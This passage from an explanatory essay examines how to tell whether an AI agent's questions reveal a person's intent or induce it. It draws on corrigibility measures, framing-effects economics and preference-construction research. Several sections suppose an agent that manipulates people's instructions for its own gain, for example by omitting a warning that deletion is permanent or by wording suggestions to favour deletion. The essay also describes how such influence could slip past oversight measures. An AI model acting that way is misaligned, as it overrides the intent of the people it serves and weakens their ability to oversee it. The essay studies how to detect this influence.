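This is the typical-helper baseline with a range instead of a single figure. Suppose twenty human assistants each handled the folder for a group of people, and the share of people who had their drafts deleted ranged from 35% to 50% across the assistants. The agent's 41% would be unremarkable, while 60% would need an explanation. A request like "help me decide what to keep" would presumably produce a wider range, because people who ask for advice expect it to affect them.

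### How far people can change the agent

Instead of measuring the agent's influence on people, Alex Turner measures people's influence on the agent in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021). This doesn't require a baseline. The measure is

$$\max_{p(\Pi^{\text{human}})} I\left(\pi^H_t;\, \pi^{AI}_n \mid s_t,\, \pi^{AI}_t\right)$$

where $\pi^H_t$ is the person's policy now, $\pi^{AI}_n$ is the agent's policy at a later time $n$, and $s_t$ is the current situation. $I$ is mutual information. The maximum is over every way of spreading probability across the policies that a person could think of and carry out.

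Suppose a person can say either "delete" or "archive". If the agent reliably adopts whichever policy they name, the measure is one bit. If the agent ignores the answer or forces everyone to say "delete", the measure is zero. If it overrides 30% of attempts to say "archive", the measure is about 0.50 bits.

A suggestion doesn't override anyone, though. In Turner's toy example, a person and an AI decide whether to paint a room red or blue. Manipulation lowers the score because it has a set chance of working whatever the person does, but persuasion doesn't, because people could ignore it if they tried. By this logic, "I suggest deleting the old drafts" leaves the score at the full one bit, whether it sways 11% of people or 60%. Because the measure reflects what people could do, it misses framing effects, which depend on what they actually do.

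The toy example also relies on someone having already decided which actions are manipulative. One commenter objected that a real AI could use any form of influence the definition left out, which is also a problem with penalties for manipulation. The same commenter pointed out that the maximum can include policies nobody would adopt, so an AI that obeyed only people who first entered a torture chamber would score highly. Turner notes that an AI that did the opposite of every order could also score highly, because mutual information doesn't measure whether the AI's response is the one the person wanted.

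The measure also doesn't weigh policies by how good they are. In another commenter's example, with $10^{30}$ good policies and $10^{50}$ bad ones, free choice among the good policies scores about 100 bits and free choice among the bad ones about 166. Turner presents the measure as a way to quantify one aspect of corrigibility, not as a solution, and warns against letting a capable AI optimize it.

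A less formal idea in the same post may be more useful for experiments. If people who like red shoes buy red ones after hearing an argument, and people who like blue shoes buy blue ones, their choices still reflect what they want. If everyone buys red shoes regardless of their goals, that is manipulation. Researchers can check for this by measuring how people differ beforehand and whether their instructions still differ after the question. In the earlier example, the gap between people who usually keep files and people who usually clear them out was 60 points after a suggestion to archive and 50 after a suggestion to delete, so habits still mattered a great deal. This check could miss a push that affects both groups equally, so it can't replace a comparison between arms.

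### Effects and incentives

All these measures concern the effects that the agent and people have on each other. Much of the theory of corrigibility instead tries to remove the agent's reason for influencing people. One method, called causal indifference, scores the agent as if its actions couldn't change the instruction it receives. Take the agent that earns 10 points for a job that ends in deletion and 7 for one that ends in archiving. If developers give the two possible answers equal weight no matter what the agent says, the agent scores 8.5 points however it asks, so it gains nothing by pushing deletion. But it also gains nothing by warning people that deletion is permanent. If writing the warning lowers its score by 0.1 points, the agent will leave it out.

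Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyze this gap for instructions to shut down. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Indifference removes its incentive to control whether people tell it to stop, but doesn't give it a reason to make sure that they are properly informed. For that, Carey and Everitt introduce a condition called vigilance. A person is vigilant if

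$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \;\Rightarrow\; H = 0$$

Here $U$ is how well things go for the person, $pa^H$ is what they know, $S = 0$ means the agent shuts down, and $H = 0$ means the person asks it to. In words, the person asks for shutdown whenever they should expect, given what they know, to be worse off if the agent carries on.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent benefits the person, or at least does no harm on average, if it ensures the person is vigilant, obeys requests to shut down, and never makes itself so indispensable that shutting it down would be harmful. But to prove that indifference achieves all this, they have to assume that an indifferent agent leaves people vigilant, because an agent with no reason to mislead people may still leave them uninformed.

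Vigilance compares the person's instruction with the right one, regardless of what they would otherwise have said. An agent that changed someone's mind by pointing out a real danger would score well by this standard, but badly if the baseline were an agent that does nothing. Applying the standard directly, however, requires knowing what is good for the person. As Carey and Everitt point out, developers who knew that could build an agent to pursue it and would have little need for instructions.

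Their conditions also permit some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Vigilant people wouldn't shut it down, since they would be better off overall.

Carey and Everitt define control by the agent's behavior and its results. The 2015 requirements from Soares and colleagues are partly about intention, since they forbid attempts to manipulate. Hudson (2025) focuses on incentives, calling a goal corrigible if it doesn't give an AI a reason to avoid proper changes to its goals or shutdown. Carey and Everitt argue that a definition based on behavior is easier to test because it doesn't require access to the agent's internals or assumptions about its design.

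An agent can influence people's instructions without any incentive to do so. If it learned from its training text that people who tidy folders usually delete things, it may suggest deletion and lead many people to ask for it. Another agent may gain from deletion and call the drafts "clutter" for that reason, yet change nobody's instructions because people ignore the word. An experiment that compares instructions would detect the first agent's influence but miss the second agent's attempt.

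To look for an incentive, researchers would have to vary what the agent gains and watch its questions instead of people's answers. They could train two copies of the agent, one in a setting where deletion takes fewer steps and one where archiving does. If each copy came to suggest whichever option was easier for it, its wording would seem to depend on what it gains. If both kept suggesting deletion, habit would be the likelier explanation. People lose their drafts in either case, but developers may be able to train away a habit of wording, whereas an agent with an incentive will tend to find another way to influence people's answers.

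## What do answers that stay the same across wordings reveal about intent?

If a person would say "delete" whether the agent suggested deleting the old drafts or archiving them, the choice of suggestion can't have produced that answer. The answer is therefore fairly good evidence of which option the person prefers. Even if each person answers only once, researchers can estimate how many people would give the same answer either way and which option those people prefer. They can learn much less about what people prefer when their answer would change with the suggestion.

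The most developed method comes from economics. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018 working paper, published in a journal in 2020), Goldin and Reck try to recover people's preferences from choices that depend partly on arbitrary features of the situation. They open with a hypothetical company that wants to use its customers' data, where 40% of customers allow this if they have to opt in and 65% if they have to opt out. We can use the same figures for the drafts and suppose that 40% of people ask for deletion after a suggestion to archive and 65% after a suggestion to delete.

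### What the method assumes

Let $D_i$ be 1 if the agent suggests deletion to person $i$ and 0 if it suggests archiving. Person $i$ would answer $Y_i(1)$ if the agent suggested deletion and $Y_i(0)$ if it suggested archiving, and $Y_i$ is the answer they actually give. An answer is 1 for "delete" and 0 for "archive". $Y_i^*$ is the option they prefer, meaning the one that better serves their own aims. A consistent chooser would give the same answer under every frame studied, so here $Y_i(0) = Y_i(1)$.

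The method rests on four assumptions:

| Assumption | In symbols | For the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| The preference doesn't depend on the frame | $Y_i^*$ is the same whether $D_i$ is 0 or 1 | The suggestion doesn't change which option is better for the person |
| Frames are random | $(Y_i(0), Y_i(1)) \perp D_i$ | Chance decides who gets which suggestion |
| Consistent choosers get what they prefer | $Y_i(0) = Y_i(1) \Rightarrow Y_i = Y_i^*$ | Anyone who would delete after either suggestion prefers deletion |
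| The frame pushes everyone it moves in the same direction | $Y_i(1) \ge Y_i(0)$ | Nobody defies the agent by choosing whatever it didn't suggest |

Economists usually assume that everyone prefers what they choose. That can't be true of people who choose whichever option the agent suggests, since they would have to prefer deletion to archiving and archiving to deletion. Goldin and Reck keep the assumption only for people whose choice doesn't change with the frame.

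### Answers that go against the suggestion

Suppose the agent suggests archiving and someone says "delete". If nobody defies the agent, this person would also have said "delete" after a suggestion to delete. They are therefore a consistent chooser who prefers deletion. This describes 40% of the people who got the suggestion to archive and, because chance formed the groups, about 40% of everyone. By the same reasoning, the 35% who archived after a suggestion to delete would have archived either way. Together they make up 75% of people, and the share of them who prefer deletion is

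$$\frac{\bar{Y}(0)}{\bar{Y}(0) + 1 - \bar{Y}(1)} = \frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.35} \approx 0.53$$

where $\bar{Y}(0)$ and $\bar{Y}(1)$ are the shares who delete after each suggestion.

The other 25% follow the suggestion, so their answers don't show what they prefer. Depending on how many of them prefer deletion, between 40% and 65% of the whole population could prefer it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether most people want the drafts deleted, although most consistent choosers do.

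An answer that agrees with the suggestion is less informative than one that goes against it. Among people who say "delete" after a suggestion to delete, only 40 out of 65 (about 62%) would have said so anyway. But if the agent suggests archiving, everyone who says "delete" would have said so anyway, as long as nobody says it just to defy the suggestion. An agent that needs permission for something irreversible could therefore suggest the reversible option and put more trust in any answer that goes against it. However, some people will then archive drafts they would rather have deleted.

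Averaging the two groups would be simpler and gives 52.5% for deletion. That is close to 53% only because both figures are near one half. In the earlier invented figures, 10% of people who usually keep old files delete them after a suggestion to archive, and 40% do after a suggestion to delete. The average is 25%, but 10% delete under either suggestion and 60% archive under either, so only 14% of these consistent choosers prefer deletion. Averaging counts the people who follow the agent as half for deletion and half for archiving, which pulls the result toward 50%. *Framing Effects in Survey Research* (Goldin and Reck, 2016) shows that surveys have the same problem when they randomize the wording of a question and pool the answers.

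The corrected figure is less precise than it looks. If $m$ is the estimated share of consistent choosers who prefer deletion and $C$ is the share of people who choose consistently, the *Online Appendix* by Goldin and Reck (2018) gives its variance as

$$\text{Var}(m) \approx \left(\frac{1-m}{C}\right)^2 \text{Var}(\bar{y}_0) + \left(\frac{m}{C}\right)^2 \text{Var}(\bar{y}_1)$$

where $\bar{y}_0$ and $\bar{y}_1$ are the shares who delete in the two samples. With 500 people per arm, the 53% has a margin of error of about four points either way. By the standards used earlier for sample sizes, showing that most consistent choosers prefer deletion would take nearly 1,500 people per arm. The stronger the suggestions are, the fewer consistent choosers there will be, and the larger the margin becomes.

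### Pension enrollment

Goldin and Reck apply the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that changed its pension plan in April 1998. New employees previously had to sign up, but after the change the firm enrolled them unless they opted out. Of the employees who had to sign up, 49.1% participated in the plan, compared with 85.9% of those enrolled automatically.

By the same arithmetic as for the drafts, 63.2% of employees would have made the same choice under either policy, and 77.7% of those employees preferred to be in the plan. The share of all employees who preferred to be in the plan was between 49.1% and 85.9%.

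The firm didn't assign employees to the two policies at random. Goldin and Reck compare people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after, and regard the two groups as similar. But the later group was somewhat younger and lower paid, with 58% earning less than $30,000, compared with 48% of the earlier group. Lower-paid employees were less inclined to join, so the comparison probably slightly understates the effect of automatic enrollment.

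What about the 36.8% of employees whose choice depended on the policy? Their preferences are what a firm would most want to know when it chooses a default, and estimating them takes further assumptions:

| Assumption about employees whom the default moved | Share of them who prefer the plan | Share of all employees who prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They want the same as consistent choosers | 77.7% | 77.7% |
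| They are no keener on the plan than consistent choosers | 0% to 77.7% | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent choosers of the same income, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They follow the default because they have little at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The people whom the default moved probably differed from everyone else in what they wanted. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 40 points more likely to prefer the plan. Matching people by income and other characteristics accounts only for the differences that researchers can observe.

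The estimate in the bottom row comes from a model in which people overrule a default only if the gain is worth the effort. In that model, people who accept whichever default the firm sets mostly value the two options about equally, so their preferences are more evenly split.

### People who follow the agent's suggestion

Matching can also be applied to the drafts example, where half the people usually keep old files and half usually clear them out. By this method, 14% of consistent choosers who usually keep files prefer deletion, compared with 88% of those who usually clear them out. Among people who follow the suggestion, 60% usually keep files. If they want the same things as consistent choosers with the same habit, about 44% of them prefer deletion, as do about 51% of all participants.

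Matching people on whether they habitually keep files may not be enough. De Bresser and Knoef (2025), in *Different defaults affect different groups differently*, ran a survey experiment on retirement saving in the Netherlands. One default suspended people's pension contributions for three years, and another doubled them for the same period. Each raised the share choosing that option by 22 percentage points, but they affected different people. The default to suspend contributions had the strongest effect on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while the default to double them mainly affected patient people, people who don't procrastinate and especially impulsive people. Similarly, people who accept a suggestion to delete files may differ from those who accept a suggestion to archive them in ways that a questionnaire about filing habits would miss.

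Researchers could instead vary how easily people are swayed. Suppose the agent makes the same two suggestions to further groups, but only by adding the word "suggested" in small print next to an option. Goldin and Reck illustrate this approach with invented figures that would look like this for the drafts:

| | Strong suggestion | Faint suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Delete if the agent suggests archiving | 40% | 45% |
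| Delete if the agent suggests deletion | 65% | 50% |
| Consistent choosers | 75% | 95% |
| Consistent choosers who prefer deletion, as a share of everyone | 40% | 45% |

Making the suggestion fainter adds 20 points to the share of consistent choosers but only five points to the share who consistently prefer deletion. So only a quarter of the people moved by the strong suggestion but not the faint one prefer deletion. The possible share of the whole population that prefers deletion also narrows, from 40–65% to 45–50%. Most consistent choosers in the original experiment prefer deletion, but at least half of the population prefers archiving, so treating those choosers as representative of everyone would have given the wrong answer.

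This works only if the change affects how easily people are swayed without affecting what they want. Goldin and Reck also suggest varying time pressure, or having some people memorize a ten-digit number before they choose. Time pressure seems risky for clarifying questions, because people with more time may remember the interview notes in one of the drafts and so come to prefer archiving.

### When the question conveys a fact

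The method assumes that the frame has no bearing on which option is better for the person. That assumption fails if the agent says "I suggest archiving, since deletion is permanent" in one version and only "I suggest deleting" in the other. The 25% who archive after the first version but would delete after the second may have learned something that matters to them. If so, the 40% who still delete after the warning would be the best estimate of what informed people want, but the method would treat the warning as only a change in wording and give a range of 40% to 65%.

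A suggestion without a reason can cause the same problem if people take it as advice. Goldin and Reck consider whether employees in the pension plan might have seen automatic enrollment as a recommendation from their employer. They doubt it, because if the default contribution rate had looked like advice, employees who weren't automatically enrolled might have switched to it too, and they didn't. This evidence isn't decisive, since people who have already made a choice may ignore good advice to avoid the bother of changing. People also seem more likely to read advice into an agent's suggestion than into a pension default.

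Random assignment is easier to guarantee, since researchers can let chance choose the suggestion instead of the agent.

### When every version has the same flaw

Suppose that 35% of people archive the drafts after either suggestion, and that 20% of all people are in this group but would have liked to leave the drafts where they are. Neither version offers this, so they archive both times and the method counts them as preferring archiving. They may prefer it to deletion, but it isn't what they wanted. Only adding the missing option would reveal this. Goldin and Reck extend the method to three or more options if these have a natural order. Deleting, archiving and leaving in place, for example, can be ordered from keeping the least to keeping the most.

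People can also make the same mistake under every version. Someone who declines a pension under both policies may be giving too much weight to their next paycheck. Goldin and Reck estimate that most consistent choosers under 30 who earned less than $20,000 preferred not to join. This could be shortsightedness, but employees could keep the employer's contributions only after two years, so those who expected to leave sooner had a good reason not to join. Different groups' estimated preferences closely tracked the share of their members still at the firm two years later, which supports the explanation that people declined because they expected to leave. Researchers studying an agent could likewise check whether people who consistently chose deletion later looked for the deleted drafts.

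An influence that the experiment doesn't vary can also look like a settled preference. In the earlier factorial example, "Delete" came first in two of the four versions of a window. In those two, 44% of people deleted when "Delete" was ticked and 26% when "Archive" was ticked. By the method, 82% were consistent choosers, of whom 32% preferred deletion. But only 22% deleted when "Archive" was both ticked and listed first. Comparing that 22% with the 44% gives 78% consistent choosers, of whom 28% preferred deletion. The 4% of people no longer counted as consistent had seemed set on deletion only because it was listed first both times.

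Goldin and Reck show that if each feature always pushes in the same direction, the two most extreme versions are enough to find the people whom neither the tick nor the order would move. Measuring the separate effects of the tick and the order takes all four versions.

### When people defy the agent

The method counts anyone who goes against the agent's suggestion as a consistent chooser, so it wrongly includes defiant people, who would go against either suggestion. Suppose 10% of people are defiant. The same deletion rates of 40% and 65% would then come from 30% who delete either way, 25% who archive either way, 35% who follow the agent and 10% who defy it. Consistent choosers would make up 55% of people rather than 75%, but the share of them who prefer deletion would hardly change, at 30/55, or about 55%.

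This estimate holds up fairly well because random assignment splits the defiant people evenly. Half of them get the suggestion to archive and seem to prefer deletion, while the other half seem to prefer archiving, which pulls the result toward 50%. Even if some people defy the agent, Goldin and Reck can still conclude that, as long as there are some consistent choosers, at least 53% of them prefer deletion (or, in the pension example, at least 77.7% prefer the plan).

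The range for the whole population suffers much more. Without that assumption, the share of people who prefer deletion, $\mathbb{E}[Y_i^*]$, satisfies only

$$\max\{\bar{Y}(0) + \bar{Y}(1) - 1,\; 0\} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[Y_i^*] \;\le\; \min\{\bar{Y}(0) + \bar{Y}(1),\; 1\}$$

For the drafts, this widens the range from 40–65% to 5–100%. For the pension plan, it rules out only values below 35%.

Goldin and Reck also show that most people may prefer an option that only a minority chooses under every frame. Suppose 30% delete after a suggestion to archive and 40% after a suggestion to delete. It would seem obvious that most people want the drafts archived, but these figures could come from the following groups:

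| Share of people | If the agent suggests archiving | If the agent suggests deletion | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Delete | Archive | Deletion |
| 40% | Archive | Delete | Deletion |
| 30% | Archive | Archive | Archiving |

Here, 70% prefer deletion. This case is extreme because it requires a lot of defiance and requires everyone whose answer depends on the suggestion to prefer deletion. But it shows that a majority under every wording doesn't prove what most people want.

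Researchers can look for defiance by checking whether any group moves against the frame. In the pension data, automatic enrollment raised participation in every group that Goldin and Reck could distinguish by income, age, sex and race. This check can reveal a group where defiance is common, but it can't detect a few defiant people in a group where more people go along with the frame. Researchers could detect them by asking the same people twice with different suggestions, as long as they allow for people who would change their answers anyway.

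### A stricter standard

Economists can also leave options unranked when a person's choices conflict. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; journal version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. By this rule, deletion ranks above archiving for someone who asks for deletion under every frame. The two options have no ranking for someone who follows whichever option the agent suggests, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that ambiguity.

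They also avoid treating choices as evidence of a hidden preference. On their view, choices can guide decisions on a person's behalf simply because they are that person's choices. The approach therefore doesn't need to assume that consistent choosers get what they really want, but it also can't show whether a question revealed an existing intent or created one.

Bernheim and Rangel allow researchers to disregard choices people made while confused or manipulated. If there were good evidence that "I suggest deleting" misled people about what the agent had found in the folder, researchers could set aside the answers given after that wording and use the rest. But the answers alone can't show which suggestion misled people, so this evidence would have to come from another source.

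Goldin and Reck object that most data record each person's choice under only one frame, so researchers usually can't tell whose choices conflict between frames. The stricter standard also leaves out people whose choices change with the frame, although they are the ones a developer's wording affects.

### What agreement proves

If a person would give the same answer under every wording studied, the differences between those wordings didn't influence the answer. This conclusion doesn't depend on any theory of why suggestions work. The answer still may not match the person's intent, because the questions may share a flaw or leave out what the person wanted.

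Getting the same answer to both wordings also doesn't show that the person had the intent before the agent asked. Both suggestions mention the drafts, which may lead a person to form a wish on the spot that no rewording would change. An experiment that only compares ways of asking can't distinguish this person from someone who had planned all week to delete the drafts.

Answers that change with the wording also don't show that a person had no intent. Someone may want the drafts archived but accept deletion because correcting the agent is too much trouble. The estimates for pension savers who were swayed by the default are likewise based on the assumption that these people had preferences. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that not everyone will accept this. For readers who think that people swayed by a frame have no preferences worth counting, the analysis applies only to the consistent choosers.

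## What if the person had no settled intent before the question?

If a person had no settled intent, there is no earlier wish to compare their answer with. Researchers can still measure how much the answer depends on the way the agent asked, and check whether the person formed the wish under reasonable conditions. But each of these checks can be wrong, and asking people whether they stand by the result is one of the weaker ones.

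A revealed intent is one the person already had, or was already committed to, before the question brought it out. An induced intent is one the person wouldn't have had without the particular way the agent asked. Someone who has planned all week to delete the old drafts clearly has an intent to reveal. Someone who has never thought about the drafts may still be committed to archiving them, for example because they want to keep anything irreplaceable and one draft holds the only copy of some interview notes. But a person who has forgotten the drafts, is unlikely to miss them, and has no other aim that favors one treatment may also answer "archive" when the agent asks.

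If the person had no settled intent, the agent's question didn't reveal one. If they would have said "archive" however the agent asked, the agent's wording didn't induce that intent. If they would have followed whatever the agent suggested, the suggestion induced their intent but didn't displace another wish. The method that economists applied to pension enrollment can't settle such cases, because it assumes that each person has a preferred option regardless of how the choice is framed, and this person may not have one.

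### Preferences made on the spot

Decades of psychology research support the objection. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews experiments in which people's preferences depended on how researchers asked for them. Slovic also cites Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, who thought that people often make up their preferences in the course of answering.

The main evidence is the preference reversal, in which people rank two options one way when they choose between them and the other way when they put a price on each. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated it on the floor of a Las Vegas casino with bets like these, where a chip was worth 25 cents:

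| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12, for 12 chips | 1 in 12, for 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, for 79 chips | 10 in 12, for 5 chips |

Both bets win nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when players named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they asked more for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

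Slovic explains that people who name a price tend to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, while people who choose focus more on the chances of winning. The form of the question therefore affects which facts count most. As this explanation predicts, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a restaurant dinner instead of cash. Economists who set out to discredit the finding added financial incentives and many other controls, but the reversals persisted.

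Another experiment is closer to the choices an agent might offer. When people chose between two road safety programs, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the program that saved more lives. Similarly, an agent could ask whether someone wants to pay to archive the drafts, or how much archiving would have to cost before they would rather delete them. Both questions seem fair, but which one the agent asks might determine whether people appear to favor archiving.

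People may not make up every preference as they go. Slovic applies the idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Preference reversals disappeared in some experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Someone who tidies a similar folder every week has probably worked out what they want.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

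*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) found that people who make up preferences on the spot can still give answers that look very orderly. In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the highest price they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so careless answers could cost them money.

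The digits should have been irrelevant, but students whose numbers were in the highest fifth would pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the lowest fifth. The digits worked as an anchor, a starting number that pulls later judgments toward it. Even so, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product they liked better, but not how much either was worth to them.

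Ariely and colleagues then had 132 people name the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. Everyone had already heard 30 seconds of it, so they knew what they were pricing. Some were first asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. The 10-cent group went on to ask for 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, as people with settled preferences would. The gap between the groups did not appear to narrow over nine rounds.

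A further experiment tested whether people were just following the latest number they had seen. The 44 participants heard three different noises and considered a hypothetical payment for each. One group saw 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and the other saw the same amounts in reverse. For the last noise, the group that started at 10 cents asked for an average of 45 cents and the group that started at 90 asked for 63, so the first number mattered more than the latest one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people treat their first answer as a precedent and try to be consistent with it.

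If a person had no settled intent before the question, giving the same answer repeatedly is weaker evidence of a preference. If an agent's first question leads someone to archive the drafts in one folder, they may archive them in the next ten because they did so before. Researchers who observed only the later folders would see what looks like a firm preference. This problem doesn't affect consistent choosers, who would give the same answer however the question was framed, as long as researchers count only each person's first answer.

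It is uncertain how strong such anchors usually are. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* uses the original study's manipulation and reports very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for simple lotteries. But whether a replication has failed can also depend on interpretation. In the Data Colada blog post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue that another team's announced failure to replicate was entirely consistent with the original results. The $16 and $56 are therefore a poor guide to how far an agent's question would move anyone. The argument about precedents requires only that some people are unsure at the start.

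### The first instruction as a standard

When a person's wishes seem to change, their first instruction may not have reflected a settled intent. In Li and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4, one participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. Li and colleagues conclude that people may not clearly and completely understand their own preferences, especially on technical subjects.

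Perhaps this participant had always been happy with university addresses and forgot about them when writing the rule. Or perhaps they had no view on .edu addresses until they saw one. Either way, a program that enforced the first instruction would have rejected an address the person was willing to accept. GPT-4 was slightly worse at predicting people's later judgments about email addresses when it was given the paragraphs they had written about their preferences than when it was given no information, although Li and colleagues say this could be noise.

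The later answer isn't necessarily right either. People who see one harmless-looking address may approve it without thinking about the rule they would want for thousands of other addresses. A researcher who finds that an instruction changed still has to determine which conditions put the person in a better position to decide.

### Helping people form preferences

Some researchers want agents to help people form preferences. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that developers wrongly assume people could state their preferences in full if an agent asked. A first-time buyer of hiking boots may not know that tread depth affects where they can safely walk, so asking which depth they prefer is useless until someone explains this.

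Their model, COPREF, represents what a person has a view on after $t$ turns of conversation as a preference state $S_t$. This is a subset of all the features that could matter, $\mathcal{F}$, and it grows when the agent does something that lets the person form a view:

| Type of feature | What the person needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A clarifying question | Price |
| Experience | Examples to look at | A neckline they recognize as right when they see it |
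| Credence | An explanation | Which of two unfamiliar fabrics to choose |

Examples and explanations can also bring out a view on a search feature. Once a feature has entered the state, it never leaves.

Saracay and colleagues tested the idea with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as collar or material, participants could answer a question, say they didn't care, or say they were unsure and request examples or an explanation. Every participant was unsure about at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation.

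These figures support the claim that people often lack a ready answer. They are weaker evidence that examples and explanations helped, because the study had no group that got the same question again without them. Some people may have written something just because the researchers had asked twice. The study also didn't vary the examples, so it can't show whether different sweaters would have led people to a different collar.

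For a larger test, Saracay and colleagues built COSHOP, a benchmark with 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item that a real person bought or rated highly. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, then recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences formed so far. The researchers used the real person's history to decide which features the shopper would already have a view on. For example, if the person's purchases had included a far higher share of black clothes than the catalog did, the shopper counted as already knowing that they wanted black.

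The five language models did well when they knew everything the shopper wanted but poorly when they had to help the shopper work it out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given complete preferences, but only 27.6% of the time after a conversation. GPT-5.2's success rate was 57.0% when questions alone could bring out every preference and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. No model exceeded 56% on any kind of product. The models rarely offered explanations, and one in five of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm something they had already said clearly. Newer models may do better, but the results suggest that clarifying questions alone leave much of a preference unformed.

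The agent can't change what a simulated shopper wants, although Saracay and colleagues write about constructing preferences. The target item fixes the preferred value of each feature in advance, and the conversation only determines which values the shopper becomes aware of. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended "cotton or a stretch fabric" for an everyday dress, and the shopper replied that they wanted cotton because the target was made of cotton. A real person with no view on fabric might have chosen the stretch fabric if the agent had praised it more.

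Bias appears in COSHOP as a cause of mistakes because there is a right item for the shopper to pick. Saracay and colleagues note that a report strongly slanted toward one item makes the right one harder to pick. Without a target, an agent could persuade a shopper to prefer whatever it recommended, and the shopper would pick that item and be pleased with the match. If developers trained agents on real conversations and rewarded them for the number of preferences people expressed, they would also be rewarding agents for giving people opinions about collars they had never cared about.

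Researchers could measure this risk by varying the agent's help, as they would vary the wording of a question. An agent helping someone decide what to do with the forty drafts might open one as an example. If it opens a shopping list for half the people and the interview notes for the other half, the difference in their instructions shows how much the choice of example matters. However, knowing that the drafts include interview notes is also relevant to the decision, so a better comparison would show everyone both files and vary the order.

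### Checking how a preference formed

If the person had no earlier preference to match, the new one has to be judged by the process that produced it. Slovic cites a proposal that people who survey the public about environmental policy should act like architects, who build a defensible expression of value, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. He also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that if patients form preferences while a doctor informs them, the doctor can't avoid influencing the result, and should do so consciously without dominating the patient. MacLean offers no simple guidelines for telling when a doctor's influence becomes domination, but several tests seem possible for agents.

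The most obvious approach is to record people's intent beforehand. This works best if the form lets them say they haven't decided, as the sweater study did, since a forced answer would create the preference that researchers want to check for. But the rule about .com addresses shows that a recorded intent can describe what someone wants poorly. A blank can mislead too, because a person who writes nothing about the drafts may have aims that already favor archiving. Researchers could record those aims instead, but they would then have to judge for themselves which treatment of the drafts best fits an aim like "keep whatever I can't replace".

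Another test gives some people the same facts without a question. They read that the folder contains forty old drafts, one of which has the only copy of some interview notes, and that the agent can delete or archive the drafts. If they end up wanting the same things as the people the agent questioned, the facts probably explain the result. But the researchers still have to ask these readers what they want in some way, and the gambling experiments show that two reasonable ways of asking can produce opposite rankings. The test also compares groups, so it can't show whether the facts led a particular person to form a wish.

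Researchers can also ask again after a delay. As Simon and colleagues (2008) note, people often change their preferences while making a decision, so an answer given in the middle of a conversation may not last. Suppose, as in the earlier figures, that 65% of people ask for deletion after a suggestion to delete and 40% after a suggestion to archive, and the agent doesn't act on their answers yet. A week later, researchers ask everyone the same open question. If the shares are now 54% and 50%, the gap has shrunk from 25 points to 4, so the suggestions' influence was mostly temporary.

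A gap that lasts is harder to interpret. People may have formed a real preference, or they may just be repeating their first answer, as people seemed to do when they priced the noises. A lasting gap is therefore weak evidence that people had those wishes all along, although a gap that fades is good evidence that the suggestion produced it. The test is even less useful for judging one person, who may reasonably change their mind within a week.

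The agent could instead disclose its slant and invite people to revise their answers. It might write, "I suggested deleting the drafts. When I suggested archiving to other people, they asked for deletion less often. Do you want to change your answer?" If the disclosure undid the influence, the two groups' final instructions should become similar. In the study of medical forms by Halpern and colleagues, patients had a similar chance to revise, and none changed a decision about care.

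People may keep their answer for reasons other than being happy with it. They may want to save effort, doubt that a suggestion affected them, or fear making things worse. In *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight experienced users of language models. One hesitated to request changes to an answer that was 90% right, in case the good part got lost. Other people may switch only because they resent the agent's influence, and end up with an option that suits them less.

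### Defending a choice one didn't make

The most direct test is to ask people whether they endorse the instruction they gave. Research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they got something other than what they chose, gives some reason to distrust their answers.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. Sometimes the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Otherwise they usually explained the choice without hesitation, and some gave reasons that fitted only the face in front of them, such as liking the woman's earrings when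 the woman they had originally chosen wore none.

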